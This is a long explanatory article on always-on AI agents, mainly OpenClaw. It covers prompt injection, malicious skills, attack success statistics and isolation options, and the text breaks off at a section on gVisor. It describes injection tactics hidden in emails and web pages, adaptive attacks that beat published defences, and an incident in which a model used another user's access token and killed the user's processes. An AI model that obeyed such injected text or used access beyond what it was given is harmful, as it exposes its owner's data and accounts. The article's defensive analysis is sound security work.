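# Isolating always-on AI agents and designing for a successful prompt injection

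## What is an always-on agent, and what does it put at risk?

An always-on agent is a language model that a continuously running program connects to tools and accounts, so that it can act without a new request from its owner. It can answer messages, clear an inbox, keep a calendar, fill in web forms and run commands on a computer at any hour. It reads text written by strangers, some of whom will be attackers, and acts with its owner's credentials. In guidance on one such agent, OpenClaw, security researchers at Microsoft concluded that it should not run on an ordinary personal or work computer. They advise anyone who wants to try it to use a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or a separate physical computer, and to create accounts just for the agent. This advice follows a principle called "assume breach", which means the owner assumes that an attacker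 will one day control the agent and arranges in advance for this to do little damage.

Most of the evidence concerns OpenClaw. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay, a free, open-source project. It had two more names before becoming Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and it took its present name three days later. By early March it had about 247,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) put the figure above 330,000 in their May survey, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*. Because the program must stay running, many enthusiasts bought a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, just to run it. In *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester suggests, half in jest, that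 companies treat a wave of Mac mini purchase requests as a warning sign. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, with simpler installation and shared sessions, and reviewers faulted it for leaving protections off by default.

### One email, from arrival to memory

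The central part of an agent is the runtime, the program that passes inputs to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. It runs on a host, which may be a laptop, a Mac mini or a rented server. The owner sends it commands through a control interface, a network service that OpenClaw calls the gateway. These commands usually come from a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The model typically runs on the machines of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

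Suppose that a supplier emails the owner to move Thursday's delivery to Friday.

1. The email reaches the mailbox. If the owner has followed the Gmail set-up in OpenClaw's documentation on scheduled tasks, Gmail alerts the gateway, and the runtime can start the agent straight away. Otherwise the agent finds the email at its next routine check.
2. The runtime assembles one text for the model. It contains general instructions, notes from memory, descriptions of the available tools and the email itself.
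3. The runtime sends this text to the company that runs the model. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, has a warning about this step: emails and files can go to an outside company automatically, and the owner may not be aware of it.
4. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its settings. Here the request is to change a calendar entry from Thursday to Friday. The model cannot touch the calendar, since all it produces is text.
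5. The runtime carries out the request with a token, a string that lets a program use an account without its password. It adds the calendar's response to the text and calls the model again. The model may now ask for another tool, for example to send the supplier a confirmation.
6. When the model produces a final answer with no further tool call, the runtime delivers it to the owner's chat. Somewhere along the way the model may also have asked to save a note, such as "this supplier now delivers on Fridays".

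OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes much the same stages under more technical names, from intake and context assembly to tool execution and persistence. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle in the company's own agents, in which the model calls tools, receives the results and repeats.

In the fifth step, text becomes action, and only the runtime can stop the model's request from reaching the owner's accounts. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking for approval. The maintainers defend this in the security documentation as an intentional choice for an assistant with a single trusted owner.

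The sixth step matters because something a stranger wrote can still form part of the model's input weeks later. The model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files on the host. The long-term file loads at the start of a session, and the daily notes for today and yesterday load when the owner opens a new one. A background process that OpenClaw calls "dreaming" later distils useful material from the daily notes into the long-term file.

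### What running all day adds to a chatbot

An always-on agent starts work by itself, whereas a chatbot waits for a question and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer. In OpenClaw, for example, the agent takes a "heartbeat" turn every thirty minutes by default to check the inbox, calendar and notifications. New text from outside can therefore reach the model in up to 48 turns a day, not counting any jobs the owner has scheduled for exact times. The scheduler stores those jobs in a database, so they survive a restart.

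The agent's persistent state includes its schedules, memory, configuration and skills (add-ons that teach it particular tasks). OpenClaw's owners can also write "standing orders", which are files that give the agent permanent authority over some area of work. The runtime inserts these files into every session, so owners don't have to repeat their instructions. But if an attacker plants an instruction in one of these files, it keeps working after the email that carried it is gone.

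The agent also holds its credentials permanently, because it runs when nobody is there to log in. The same agent can reach all of the connected accounts. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with access to the messaging tool can by default send messages to other conversations and other messaging services, so text that arrived in one app can lead to a message in another.

Always-on agents also run for hours without supervision. IMDA advises owners not to leave an agent alone for extended periods, especially one that can execute commands or use accounts. The advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the reason people want these agents. The early users' stories that Forrester collects are about bots that write code all night and report in the morning. An owner who follows IMDA's advice strictly gives up much of what separates an always-on agent from a chatbot.

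Microsoft's researchers say defenders must guard an agent's identity (the tokens it uses), execution (the tools it can use to change something) and persistence (the ways a change can last from one run to the next). A chatbot in a browser tab has little of any of these. The supplier's email reached all three in six steps.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, for instance in a group chat the agent belongs to. It is indirect when the agent reads the instructions during another task, in content such as a web page, an email, a document or the output of a tool. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an owner asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page tells the agent to disclose other information from its context. Once the model complies, the owner's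 request no longer determines what the agent does.

An owner can do a fair amount to limit direct injection by restricting who can instruct the agent. On most chat channels, OpenClaw answers an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves. It also accepts only listed groups there. Shared channels have weaker protection, and IMDA warns that an agent in a company's Slack channel may take instructions from any participant without further authentication.

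These controls limit who may write to the agent, but not what it reads. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that injection remains possible even if the owner is the only person who can message the agent, because search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry instructions. The supplier's email in the example needed no approval to reach the agent, because the owner wanted the agent to read the inbox. An attacker could send a similar email with a line of white text on a white background, asking the agent to forward the latest message from the bank.

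The model cannot reliably discard that line because it receives the runtime's rules, the owner's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and it computes its reply from all of it. A conventional mail program, by contrast, keeps its code separate from the messages, so a sentence in a message cannot become a command unless a programmer made a mistake. Developers insert markers that label some text as the owner's words and other text as outside content, and they train models to give weight to these labels. But the training only instills a tendency, and no mechanism outside the model guarantees that it will follow the labels.

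Attackers can also forge the labels. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which crafted role markers blurred the boundary between the user's instructions, the assistant's earlier replies and the output of tools. OpenClaw strips the known markers of several model families from outside content and wraps that content in its own warnings. This blocks one kind of forgery, but an attacker can still write persuasive ordinary prose. The maintainers say that prompt injection is "not solved" and describe the rules in a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the text) as "soft guidance only".

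Even perfect labels would not solve the problem, because the owner wants the agent to act on some outside instructions, such as the one in the supplier's email. A model that ignored every outside request would be of little use for handling mail. The model therefore has to judge which requests fit the owner's wishes, and an attacker can write one that appears to fit. The maintainers recommend the newest and strongest models because these resist manipulation better, but they do not claim that any model resists it fully.

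OpenClaw's maintainers do not consider a successful prompt injection a vulnerability by itself. They usually close such reports without action unless the attack also got past an access rule, a tool policy or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands). In practice, this leaves the owner to decide how much a manipulated model can reach.

### Malicious skills

An attacker can get the owner to install a malicious skill instead of persuading the model. A skill consists of instructions, and sometimes code, for a task such as summarising videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. OpenClaw's users share skills on ClawHub, a public registry, often without rigorous vetting. Microsoft's researchers consider installing a skill basically the same as installing privileged code.

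The best-known count of malicious skills comes from *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), by the security company Koi. Its researcher Oren Yomtov audited the ClawHub registry with his own OpenClaw agent and validated the findings himself. At the start of February 2026, ClawHub held 2,857 skills. Koi classed 341 of them as malicious and attributed 335 of those to what looked like a single campaign. By 16 February, the registry had passed 10,700 skills and Koi's count had reached 824. If Koi had scanned the whole registry by then, the malicious share had fallen from about 12 per cent to about 8 per cent.

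Koi sells protection against this kind of software and used the same post to introduce a free scanner, so findings from other companies are useful. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites two. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in roughly 17 per cent of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks, and Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills were spreading a known program for stealing data from Macs. Unit 42 also repeats Koi's figure of 341, but IMDA lists Koi as a Palo Alto subsidiary, so this is not independent confirmation. The percentages differ, as expected with different samples of a fast-growing registry, but none suggests that malicious skills were rare. Wang and colleagues quote a higher figure from Cisco, 26 per cent of about 31,000 public agent skills, but Cisco was counting skills with at least one vulnerability, which a careless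 author can introduce without bad intent.

Most of the skills in the main campaign had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section, which was used to trick people into installing malware as a helper program. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which keeps antivirus scanners from checking the contents. On a Mac, users had to paste a line into the terminal to fetch a script that downloaded and started the malware. Koi identified this malware as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions, SSH keys (files that log a user in to other computers) and documents from common folders.

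A few skills needed no such cooperation. Two of them did search a prediction market, but a line deep in their working code also gave the attacker an interactive connection to the computer. Another, disguised as a weather tool, read the file where the agent kept its secrets and sent the contents to an outside address. Within two weeks, Koi was also finding fake security scanners.

Ordinary software bugs add to the risk. IMDA reports that OpenClaw had over 400 catalogued vulnerabilities by late April 2026, more than ten of them critical, although the developers have since fixed many.

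### What the agent inherits from the account that installs it

How much any of these attacks can cost depends on where the agent runs. Desktop operating systems mainly protect one user from another, and do much less to protect a user's data from a program that the same user started. By default, as IMDA points out, an OpenClaw agent has the privileges of the account that installed it. OpenClaw does have a sandbox that narrows this, but the owner has to switch it on. Without it, an agent on an everyday laptop has within reach:

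- Every file that the user can open, including tax returns, photographs, work documents and whatever sits in the downloads folder.
- Browser sessions, if the owner lets the agent drive the browser he uses himself. A site where he is already logged in will usually ask for no password, so the agent can act as him there. OpenClaw's default is a separate browser profile, which avoids this as long as the owner does not log in to his personal accounts in it.
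- SSH keys in the user's home folder. These extend the damage past the laptop, to servers and code repositories that accept the keys.
- Tokens and passwords that other programs have left in files the user can read, along with the agent's own. OpenClaw's maintainers tell owners to assume that anything in its state folder may contain secrets. The folder can hold credentials for WhatsApp, keys for the model provider and full transcripts of past sessions, private messages included.

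All of this makes up what security engineers call the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can read, change, send or spend after compromising one component. Moving a delivery from Thursday to Friday requires access to only one mailbox and one calendar. An agent on the owner's laptop also has access to everything else on the list, although the owner never decided to grant it.

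## Why assume that a prompt injection will eventually succeed?

Security engineers developed the "assume breach" principle for office networks years before language models were connected to email. Companies used to put most of their defences at the edge of the network, where a firewall separated it from the internet, and largely trusted any computer inside. An intruder who got past the edge could therefore move between machines with little to stop him. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the response to this weakness. The Defense Department published a strategy called "black core", which moved protection from the perimeter to individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised the idea that a computer's place on the network is no reason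 to trust it. John Kindervag later named the broader approach "zero trust" while at Forrester.

Under zero trust, designers assume that an attacker is already present and that the company's own network deserves no more trust than any other. Each user, device and program has to prove its identity and gets access only to what it needs. *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), the US National Security Agency's guidance for military networks and their suppliers, takes the same approach. It describes a breach as "inevitable or has likely already occurred", and defines assuming breach as running a system as though an adversary were already inside it. Defenders deny access by default, log and inspect changes and traffic, and prepare to assess damage and recover quickly.

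One of the NSA's examples resembles the situation of an AI agent. An attacker takes over an employee's computer through a malicious web page. On a conventional network, he uses the employee's credentials to explore, gain further privileges and copy large stores of data. On a network built for zero trust, he can still log in as the employee from the employee's own device, but he reaches only what that role and device allow. The NSA accepts that some compromise occurs, but the damage stays limited and defenders have a better chance of noticing it early.

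A hijacked agent is like that employee's computer. It holds valid tokens, connects from the usual machine, and makes requests that look much like its normal ones, so checking its identity will not expose the attacker, but limiting what that identity can reach still works. Microsoft's researchers apply this reasoning to OpenClaw. They expect any agent that can browse outside content and install extensions to process malicious input eventually, so they put containment and recovery ahead of "relying on prevention alone". They tell owners to treat the agent's whole environment as disposable.

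The NSA also warns that administrators may tire of denying access by default and always assuming a breach is under way, and that most of the benefit disappears if they do. This is a bigger problem for someone running an agent at home, who has no security staff and probably set up the agent to save work. It is a reason to prefer limits that hold without daily attention, such as running the agent on a separate machine that has no tax returns on it.

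### Can developers fix the flaw?

Developers need to plan for successful prompt injections because they cannot eliminate the attack the way they have largely eliminated SQL injection, an older one. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written site passes them to its database, which executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the site sends the database a fixed command with marked gaps. Whatever the visitor typed can only fill a gap, so the database never interprets it as a command.

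David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's December 2025 piece *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks gives programmers false hope. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no marked gaps for data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

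David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the term for a privileged program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that the worst case of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, it may be a bad use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of the 2000s, when developers built websites on databases without protecting them. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults took a decade of compromises and leaks.

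David C bases this argument on how models work and words it carefully ("may never", "a good chance"). It shows that no one can currently guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection, but it doesn't give the rate at which attacks succeed, which could in principle be very low.

OpenAI reached a similar view by attacking its own product, a browser with a built-in agent. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it when it succeeded. The attacker could try a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's full reasoning, and revise the draft before committing to it. In one attack it found, a malicious email sits in the inbox until the user asks for an out-of-office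 reply. The agent reads the email while doing this and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of this kind. It is optimistic that continuous testing can substantially reduce the real-world risk, but concedes that deterministic guarantees are "challenging". OpenAI sells the agent and has a commercial reason to call the problem solved if it could, so its agreement with a government agency that has no product to sell carries some weight.

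By March 2026 OpenAI had also changed its account of what attackers do. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a colleague's routine follow-up about a restructuring. Among the action items, the email mentions that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In tests where the user asked the agent to research that day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked half the time. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find little in such a message, because catching the attack means recognising a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

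Shadwell and Spânu compare the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but also caps refunds in software, because a customer will eventually deceive even a conscientious worker. They expect a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does. That may be right, but companies cap refunds even for workers they trust.

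### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An always-on agent gives attackers many chances, and small risks add up over many chances. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and n the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

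In an invented example, the agent meets one attack a week and each attack has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding (p). The chance that at least one has succeeded (P) is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent, after a year. It passes 50 per cent in the sixty-ninth week and reaches about 79 per cent after three years.

Here n is the number of attacks, and most of what an agent reads is harmless. An attack could arrive during any of OpenClaw's 48 routine checks a day, but that does not mean n is 48 a day. For an ordinary owner, n may be well below one a week, or well above it if the agent reads public forums.

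The more serious weakness is that the formula assumes the attempts are independent. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can be used to check this. The system card, Anthropic's report on testing the model, describes attacks by Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade had up to 200 attempts at each malicious goal and could refine its attack as it went. The single-attempt figure is the average success rate of one try. The 200-attempt figure is the share of goals for which at least one try worked. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate. All the rows are for models in extended-thinking mode, which lets them reason before acting, and without Anthropic's extra safeguards.

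| Model and setting | One attempt | 200 attempts, measured | 200 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, using a computer's graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, using a computer's graphical interface | 28.0% | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 18.3% | 70.0% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

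If attempts were independent, a success rate of 17.8 per cent per attempt would have risen to 78.6 per cent after about eight tries. Shade took 200, and had still not achieved the remaining goals. Anthropic's safeguards, mostly classifiers that look for injections and alert the model, lowered the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.6 to 9.7 per cent and the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent, which was still lower than independent attempts would produce.

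The most likely explanation is that some goals are much harder to achieve than others, and the formula overestimates the risk when it uses an average success rate across them. Suppose that two owners each receive one attack a week. One owner's agent obeys 2 per cent of the attacks, while the other's has no tool that any of them could misuse. The average success rate is 1 per cent, for which the formula gives a 79 per cent chance of a breach within three years. But the vulnerable owner's chance is 96 per cent and the other's is zero, so the true average is 48 per cent. The more the cases in a mixture differ, the further the true average falls below the formula's result. The lower average does not reduce the vulnerable owner's risk, and an owner may not know which of the two he is.

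Attempts can also depend on each other in other ways that increase the owner's risk. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, as Shade does. Anthropic also points out that a single malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target. An owner's risk might therefore stay close to zero for months, then jump when somebody publishes a text that works on the model he uses. A constant risk of 1 per cent a week would miss that jump, even if it is right on average.

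The card's 200-attempt results for computer use are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that Anthropic tested only 14 goals. If so, a single goal changes the result by about seven percentage points. Anthropic also expects lower success rates in real deployments, because Shade was optimised against Claude and the test ensured that the model could always find the injected text. The formula cannot forecast when a particular agent will fail, but it is useful as a warning that a persistent attacker can have a high success rate even when the rate for a single attempt is low, as happened in the computer-use tests.

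From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate of a single prompt injection attempt fell from 28.0 to 17.8 per cent. Without safeguards, the success rate over 200 attempts did not fall.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers who publish a defence usually report a low success rate for attacks on it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how reliable such figures are. It covered twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their developers had generally tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, or with generic search methods and little computing power. For each defence, the fourteen researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it.

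In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores the defended model's responses, and uses the promising candidates to propose better ones. One version uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes the attacks. In another, a language model mutates the best texts so far, in imitation of natural selection. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

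Ten of the twelve defences deal at least partly with prompt injection, and they work in quite different ways:

- **Careful prompting.** "Spotlighting" uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with ready-made attacks, success rates were as low as 1 per cent. The adaptive search raised them above 95 per cent for both.
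- **Training on known attacks.** Meta SecAlign, a model trained to disregard injected instructions, went from 2 per cent on the same fixed attacks to 96 per cent. StruQ, an earlier defence of this type, failed in every case tested, mostly because the attacker imitated the system's own instructions.
- **Filters.** Separate classifiers screen what goes into or comes out of the model. Three of the four, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90 per cent of the attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 per cent.
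- **Hidden checks.** MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls anyway. The search beat it 76 per cent of the time without knowing how it worked. With that knowledge, the attacker added a line asking any system that was merely summarising to ignore the instructions, and success rose to 95 per cent.

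An attacker could put one of the texts that got past a filter in the supplier's email about Thursday's delivery. The text is a note about a supposed new company policy that requires logging every calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file. It contains nothing obviously harmful, and it makes the attacker's task look like part of the user's task. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of legitimate office mail.

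On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers as a group broke every one.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, and deliberately ignored how much effort that would take. They assumed a large computing budget, and in the tests of filters they gave the attacking program the filter's confidence score. A stranger who emails an agent does not see that score and may never learn whether the agent read the message. The study is also a year old, the models behind the defences have been superseded, and it did not cover designs that enforce rules outside the model. Its 90 per cent figures are therefore not an estimate of the risk an owner faces today. But the study undermines any claim of safety that rests on a fixed list of old attacks, because defences that looked almost perfect on such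 lists were often among the easiest to break.

### Are the newest models robust enough?

Newer models have much better results, which any case for isolation has to take seriously. In Anthropic's tests of browser use, an attacker with ten attempts per scenario succeeded in 18.8 per cent of 389 scenarios against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and in 2.1 per cent against Opus 4.6. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

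Opus 5 also did well on a newer and broader benchmark, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and government testing institutes in Britain and the United States. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. If the attempts were independent, the rates after 15 tries would be roughly 3 per cent for Opus 5 and 7 per cent for Opus 4.8, so the formula is only somewhat too pessimistic here.

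If an agent met one such attack a week and each had a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding, the formula gives a risk of about 10 per cent over one year and 27 per cent over three, well below the earlier 41 and 79 per cent. An owner might reasonably decide that this much risk from expert-designed attacks does not justify a second computer.

A score of zero in a prompt injection test depends on the attacker as well as the model, and attackers can improve after the model's release. In Anthropic's computer-use test, no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, and the attack success rate against the same model rose to 28.0 per cent for one attempt and 78.6 per cent for 200.

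A perfect score on 129 scenarios also leaves room for some attacks to succeed. If the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, zero successful attacks would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. Attackers, however, deliberately look for the cases the testers missed.

Results from different dates are hard to compare because the tests keep changing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that 100 attempts broke through that model's defences 63 per cent of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.6 gives 16.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts. By then the testers had corrected grading errors and dropped direct attacks, in which the user is malicious. A reader comparing the two figures might mistake the effect of these changes for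 an improvement in the model.

The good results also apply only to particular models. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents in June 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use, with success rates for repeated attempts in several of them. OpenAI had published a single score, for known attacks through connected services, and Google had published none. OpenClaw works with models from many companies, and an owner who picks a cheaper one may find no published injection results for it. Even an owner who picks Opus 5 may not get all the protection that Anthropic tested, because some of it comes from safeguards that run on top of the model. Anthropic enables these by default in many of its own agent products, but OpenClaw is not an Anthropic product.

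### Chance multiplied by harm

Isolation is useful even if models are becoming more robust to prompt injection. The expected loss from an injection is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the harm if it does. A better model lowers the chance, while running the agent on a separate machine with separate accounts lowers the harm.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hijacked agent would cost its owner $20,000 in stolen money, lost work and repair time if it ran on an everyday laptop, but $500 if it ran on a separate machine with its own accounts. The agent faces one attack a week, and for simplicity, at most one attack succeeds in the year.

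| Chance per attack | Everyday laptop | Separate machine and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (41% in a year) | about $8,100 | about $200 |
| 0.2% (10% in a year) | about $2,000 | about $50 |

Other assumptions would change the sizes of the savings, but the savings would still multiply. An owner who has either bought the better model or isolated the agent still gains from doing the other. Isolation does save less money as models improve. In the table, it saves about $7,900 a year with the weaker model and $1,950 with the stronger one. If the chance of a successful injection fell far enough, the saving would no longer cover the price and trouble of a second machine, and the objection would be right.

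That point is further away than the injection tests alone suggest, for three reasons. The first is that prompt injection is only one route to a breach. Better resistance to it does not protect against malicious skills or flaws in the runtime, whereas a separate machine limits the damage from both.

The agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. During Anthropic's internal trials of Opus 4.6, someone asked the model to propose a code change on GitHub, where it was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used it. On another occasion, it thought one of its own processes was broken and shut down all of the current user's processes on that system. A machine with no one else's tokens or work on it would have limited both incidents.

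An average is a poor guide to losses that an owner cannot absorb. A 10 per cent chance of losing $20,000 has the same expected cost as a certain bill of $2,000, but a household with $5,000 in savings would be wise to prefer the bill. Some losses, such as a stranger copying private messages, have no price and cannot be undone. An owner who assumes breach therefore considers the worst case as well as the average, and isolation limits part of the worst-case loss.

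Isolating the agent addresses only part of the risk, because the agent can still use whatever accounts its owner connects to it. If it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out, an attacker can steal that data without touching the owner's laptop. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta".

### Why prevention is still worth the effort

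Prevention is still worthwhile. In the formula, cutting p from 1 to 0.2 per cent lowered the risk over a year from 41 to 10 per cent. In an earlier browser test, with 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0 per cent against Opus 4.5 on its own, 7.6 per cent with the company's older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, but still recommend filters as a useful but limited component because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Most attacks that reach an ordinary inbox are probably unsophisticated.

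Stricter safeguards tend to raise more false alarms, which is why developers stop short of the strictest setting. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards with new ones that raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in actual use. In the company's tests, the new safeguards let an attack through in three of 389 scenarios, compared with one for the old safeguards. Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile, and it probably was for most users, since people switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting legitimate work. But a developer who makes this tradeoff accepts that a few attacks will get through, so someone has to plan for them.

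Owners can lower the chance of a successful injection by giving the agent narrower instructions. OpenAI advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to steer the agent. It recommends assigning specific tasks and logging the agent in only to the sites each task requires. This advice suits a browser agent started for one job better than an always-on agent, because standing permission to handle whatever arrives is much of an always-on agent's appeal. The owner of an always-on agent therefore depends more on limiting the harm a successful injection can do.

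Assuming breach is a rule for designing the system. It does not require the owner to treat every message as an attack or to expect a breach by a certain date, and the agent may run for years without incident. Isolation also does not make every use of an agent acceptable. Microsoft's researchers think that for most environments the right decision may be not to deploy OpenClaw at all. An owner who could not accept having his correspondence published should not give the agent access to that mailbox, whichever machine it runs on.

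## What does each kind of isolation separate, and where does it fail?

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and restricts which files, network connections and other programs each program may use. To open a file, a program sends the kernel a request, called a system call, and the kernel checks it against its rules. An attacker who takes over the kernel can ignore those rules, so the ways of isolating an agent differ mainly in how much contact the agent has with the kernel that also protects the owner's files.

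An owner can give the agent a separate user account, a container, a container with an extra kernel in front of it, a virtual machine or a computer of its own. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but the order holds only if the owner sets each one up well. A virtual machine that can write to the owner's whole home folder offers less protection than a tightly restricted user account.

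### A separate user account

On Linux and macOS, the kernel records which user owns each file and running program, and it stops one user's programs from opening another user's private files. An agent with its own account therefore cannot read the owner's documents, browser sessions or SSH keys, as long as the permissions on those files keep other users out.

Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) describes a developer who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, under a separate user account with its permission prompts switched off. His own account contains cloud credentials, secrets from dozens of customers and a browser that is logged in everywhere. He closed his home folder to other users and gave Claude's account similar settings but no secrets. Claude has its own test databases. Its SSH key requires a password, so the developer sends code to GitHub himself. Claude has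 to ask him when a task needs administrator rights.

The agent and the owner still share the kernel, the installed programs, the network connection and every file that all users can read. A hijacked agent can reach all of these. To get further, it needs a privilege-escalation bug, which lets an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers. The developer worries about such bugs, so he now upgrades his software by hand more often, despite automatic security updates. He also suspects that a future model might find a new bug without any attacker's help, or record his keystrokes to learn the password for the SSH key.

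OpenClaw's *Security trust model* accepts a separate user account as a boundary, and recommends one account, host or rented server for each group of people who trust each other. Running two agents on one gateway does not separate them. By default, an agent without a sandbox can read and search the sessions of every other agent there, and send those agents messages. IMDA advises owners to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one all-powerful agent. On OpenClaw, that advice achieves little unless the owner also changes these defaults or runs separate gateways.

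### A container

A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows only part of the computer. The processes have their own file system, list of running programs and, usually, network interface. ADMIN Magazine's *Dialing up security for Docker containers* explains that containers do this with namespaces, a Linux kernel feature, and have no hypervisor. Docker is the best-known software for creating containers.

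A container hides more from an agent than a separate user account does. An agent in a separate account can still list many system files and see which programs are running, but an agent in a container sees only the files that came with the container and any folders the owner added.

But an agent's commands in a container still make system calls to the host's kernel, which also protects the owner's browser and documents. gVisor is a Google project that tries to fix this weakness. Its developers point out that namespaces and similar features reduce the ways to attack the kernel but still rely on it for all enforcement. A serious bug in any system call the container can use may give an attacker control of the whole host. The risk is a little lower on a Mac, because Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine. An attacker who broke the shared kernel there would control that virtual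 machine and any folders the owner had shared with it, but not yet macOS.

The container software can have flaws too. MITRE's *Authenticated Command Injection in OpenClaw Docker Execution via PATH Environment Variable* (2026) describes one, CVE-2026-24763, in OpenClaw's code for running commands in Docker. In a command injection, outside input changes the command a program runs. Here, an attacker who was already logged in could influence the commands that ran inside the container. MITRE lists no effect on the host, though the flaw is easy to mistake for an escape from the container. The severity score of 8.8 out of 10 is based on the assumption that the harm stays within the security boundary where the flaw is. OpenClaw's maintainers had fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29 by the time the record appeared on 2 February.

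An owner who had put nothing valuable in the container would have lost little to this flaw. Other flaws did concern the boundary itself. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. It placed 39 at the container boundary, including two critical and 14 of high severity. It also found that OpenClaw never enforced the isolation itself, so the strength of that isolation depended entirely on how the underlying container software was configured.

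### A container with gVisor
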